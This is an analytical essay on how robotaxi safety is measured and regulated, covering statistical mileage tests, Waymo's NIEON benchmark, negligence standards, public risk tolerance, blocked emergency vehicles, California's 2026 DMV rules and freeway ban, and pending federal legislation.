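Suppose human drivers cause 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles. If a robotaxi fleet were exactly as dangerous, the chance that it would drive n miles without a death would be

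P(no deaths) = e^(−1.25n ÷ 100,000,000)

To claim a lower rate with 95% confidence, a company needs this chance to be 5% or less. It falls to 5% when the expected number of deaths reaches 3.0, after about 240 million miles. Each death increases the number of miles required.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to claim a lower rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 240 million |
| 1 | 380 million |
| 2 | 504 million |

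A fleet that is safer than human drivers can easily fail this test. If it causes half as many deaths per mile as they do, it has only a 22% chance of completing 240 million miles without a death. If it causes 90% fewer, the chance is 74%.

The human death rate also changes. It was 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). NHTSA's early estimates are 1.20 for 2024 and 1.06 for the first half of 2025. At 1.06, a company needs about 283 million miles without a death to pass the test, and that distance grows as human drivers get safer.

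Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, but the test also depends on which deaths count. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in one of the others. Nobody would blame the Waymo, but the national rate includes every death on the road, whoever caused it, so a company that compares itself with that rate must also count deaths that were not its fault.

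### The driver who never looks away

Waymo's researchers have also built a stricter benchmark called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict"), a computer model of a sober driver who is always watching the danger. They based its reaction times on how people respond to surprises in real traffic. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022) put the model and Waymo's software into reconstructions of fatal crashes in Arizona, in place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The model driver avoided 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75%.

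This benchmark excludes the drunk and distracted drivers who worsen the human average. It can also be used to assess a single crash, as Waymo tried to do after one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The company said that the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit her, and that its model estimated an attentive human would have hit her at about 14. Waymo described the result as a demonstration of its "material safety benefit", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026).

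If those figures are right, the car braked much better than a person would have. But the model starts only when the danger appears, at the speed the robotaxi was already going. Children were arriving at the school, and the child had run out from behind a double-parked car. A careful driver might have been going 10 miles per hour on that street. The model measures reactions well, but it is a poor measure of caution, which determines how often a driver needs to react quickly. Waymo also wrote the model and ran the test, so outsiders have to trust the company's choice of when the danger began.

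### The reasonable driver of negligence law

Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, propose a benchmark that courts already use. In *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023), they argue that a company should be liable for a crash, as a negligent human would be, if an attentive, unimpaired and reasonable human driver would have avoided or reduced the harm. Otherwise, the company should owe nothing for the way the car drove.

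The Cruise accident shows the advantage of judging each act separately. A reasonable driver might also have hit the woman when she landed in front of the car, but would not have driven on with her underneath. A crash rate would count one serious injury in either case. Koopman and Widen are also concerned that a fleet could reduce total harm while shifting risk onto vulnerable people. Under their standard, an injured pedestrian has a claim however good the fleet's average safety record is, just as a human driver who runs a red light cannot defend herself by pointing to 20 years of safe driving.

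The standard is less useful to an agency deciding on a permit, because it applies only after somebody has been hurt. It also depends on victims having the money and evidence to sue. And a company could be found negligent even if its fleet saves many lives. Suppose a fleet causes 40 injuries where human drivers would have caused 100, but a reasonable driver would have avoided 30 of the 40. The company should pay for those 30, yet banning its cars would cause 60 more injuries. Courts could handle this case sensibly by using negligence law to decide compensation and leaving permits to regulators.

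### How much safer people want the cars to be

Surveys suggest that many people want self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people in China whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some were told that the risk came from self-driving cars and others that it came from human drivers. Respondents tolerated self-driving cars as readily as human drivers only if the cars were four to five times as safe. Half the respondents hoped for a traffic risk about one-hundredth of today's.

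Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) ran three studies with 4,566 participants to learn why people may reject a robotaxi that is safer than the average driver. One reason is that most people consider themselves better drivers than average. If human drivers cause 10 injuries per million miles and a driver believes her own rate is 5, a robotaxi with a rate of 7 seems less safe to her than driving herself, even though it would make the roads safer. The other reason is algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust a machine's decisions even when it performs better than a person. The researchers found both biases hard to overcome.

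These explanations apply best to people deciding whether to ride. A pedestrian may want robotaxis to be much safer than human drivers because she objects to a company putting her at risk for profit, not because she overrates her own driving. She also cannot avoid the cars by choosing not to ride.

If the law required cars to be as safe as the public demands, regulators would find it nearly impossible to check whether they met the standard for deaths. To show that its cars cause fewer than a fifth as many deaths per mile as human drivers, a company would need 1.2 billion miles without a death. To show that they cause fewer than a hundredth as many, it would need 24 billion. People's answers to hypothetical questions also change with the wording, so a regulator could not easily tell what level of safety the public wanted.

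### The argument for starting early

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argue that waiting for such a level would lead to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves compared allowing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer, under many assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve. Allowing the cars at 10% saved more lives over 30 years in every case, sometimes hundreds of thousands more.

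The earlier calculation for Britain gave a similar result, and both results depend on early vehicles continuing to improve. The RAND result also depends on robotaxi miles replacing human driving, and on early crashes not turning the public or regulators against the technology. The Cruise accident puts that last condition in doubt, because one crash and the company's handling of it took a whole fleet off the road. However, Waymo kept its permit and passengers kept riding.

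San Francisco asked for smaller steps and more data, not for a wait until the cars were near-perfect. Its approach would have delayed some of the benefit but might also have exposed Cruise's problems while fewer cars were on the road. Kalra and Groves compare dates for introducing the cars, so their results are not evidence against introducing them gradually.

### A good average and a blocked fire engine

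When a robotaxi stops in front of a fire engine without hitting anyone, the incident does not appear in the crash rate. The harm falls on someone in a burning building or a patient waiting for an ambulance.

Waymo's defenders could reply that a city should add up all the harm. Suppose robotaxis prevent 20 serious injuries a year and delay 200 emergency crews, and that one delay in 100 leads to a serious injury. The delays then cause two serious injuries a year, and the city still has 18 fewer overall. With numbers like these, withdrawing the cars would be a mistake.

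However, nobody could calculate this total in 2023, because neither the companies nor the state published the number of delays or their effects. Even a favourable total would not excuse the two injuries if the company could have prevented them cheaply. The cars could detect emergency tape better and respond to firefighters faster without becoming worse at avoiding crashes. The average can show that a city is better off with robotaxis than without them, but San Francisco was asking for robotaxis that did not block fire engines.

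An average over many miles also doesn't show whether failures happen together. When the power failed in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymos stalled and blocked junctions. If fifty cars stall on the evening of a blackout, when the fire service is already stretched, they could be dangerous, while the same number spread over a year would be a nuisance.

### California's newer rules

The state has since dealt with part of the city's complaint. Under DMV rules that apply from July 2026, robotaxi companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. They must also be able to move their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of an instruction, Jacobs reports in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*. Waymo's average response in 2023 took ten minutes.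 These limits are a different kind of benchmark, because a car can break them without crashing and the company can't excuse the violation by comparing its cars with human drivers.

Police can now also send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law. A human driver who fails to give way to a fire engine pays a $490 fine, while a notice to a robotaxi company leads the DMV to review the incident. The consequences can be more serious than a fine, because the DMV can restrict where and how fast the whole fleet drives, or revoke the permit. San Francisco's police can therefore prompt a review, but the state still decides whether to penalize the company.

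On 11 November 2026 the DMV used its power to restrict a fleet and barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. On 5 November three Waymos had driven into a construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco, and the next day another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June after similar incidents. The company said that the construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions, but it stopped freeway rides in its other markets too.

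The DMV relied on repeated intrusions among construction workers and did not need to show that Waymo crashed more often than human drivers on freeways. The utilities commission had called much the same kind of evidence anecdotal when San Francisco presented it in 2023. The DMV's approach makes more sense for rare and serious dangers. Several cars making the same mistake suggests a fault in software that the whole fleet shares, and workers would have to be hurt before a regulator had a reliable injury rate.

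### What Congress might change

Members of Congress have proposed giving the federal government more of these decisions. In 2025 Representative Vince Fong introduced a bill to let driverless lorries cross state lines under federal rules. Two years earlier, as a California legislator, he had written to the commission in support of Waymo's permit. Another 2025 bill, from Senator Edward Markey, would require companies to define the conditions their systems can handle and keep the cars within those conditions.

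The main bill on driverless cars, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would have NHTSA oversee national safety standards by September 2027. A House panel approved it by only 12 votes to 11, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*, and by mid-2026 it had not cleared the full committee responsible for car safety. A separate bill on commercial vehicles passed its committee by 62 to 2 in May, Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) reports. That bill uses the human driver as its benchmark, requiring manufacturers to show that a driverless lorry is at least as safe as a human-driven one, and leaves liability to the courts.

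The Trump administration is also working on federal requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A national rule on emergency scenes could protect firefighters in states without one.

But the SELF DRIVE Act would also stop states and cities from passing laws that "prohibit in whole or in part" the introduction of automated driving systems, according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026). Courts would probably have to decide whether a freeway ban like California's counts as a partial prohibition. The bill would also create a national crash database and bar states from requiring their own reports of the same crashes. Companies would have to report deaths, hospitalizations, airbag deployments, collisions with vulnerable road users and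 crashes that leave a vehicle needing a tow, but not a robotaxi blocking a fire engine.
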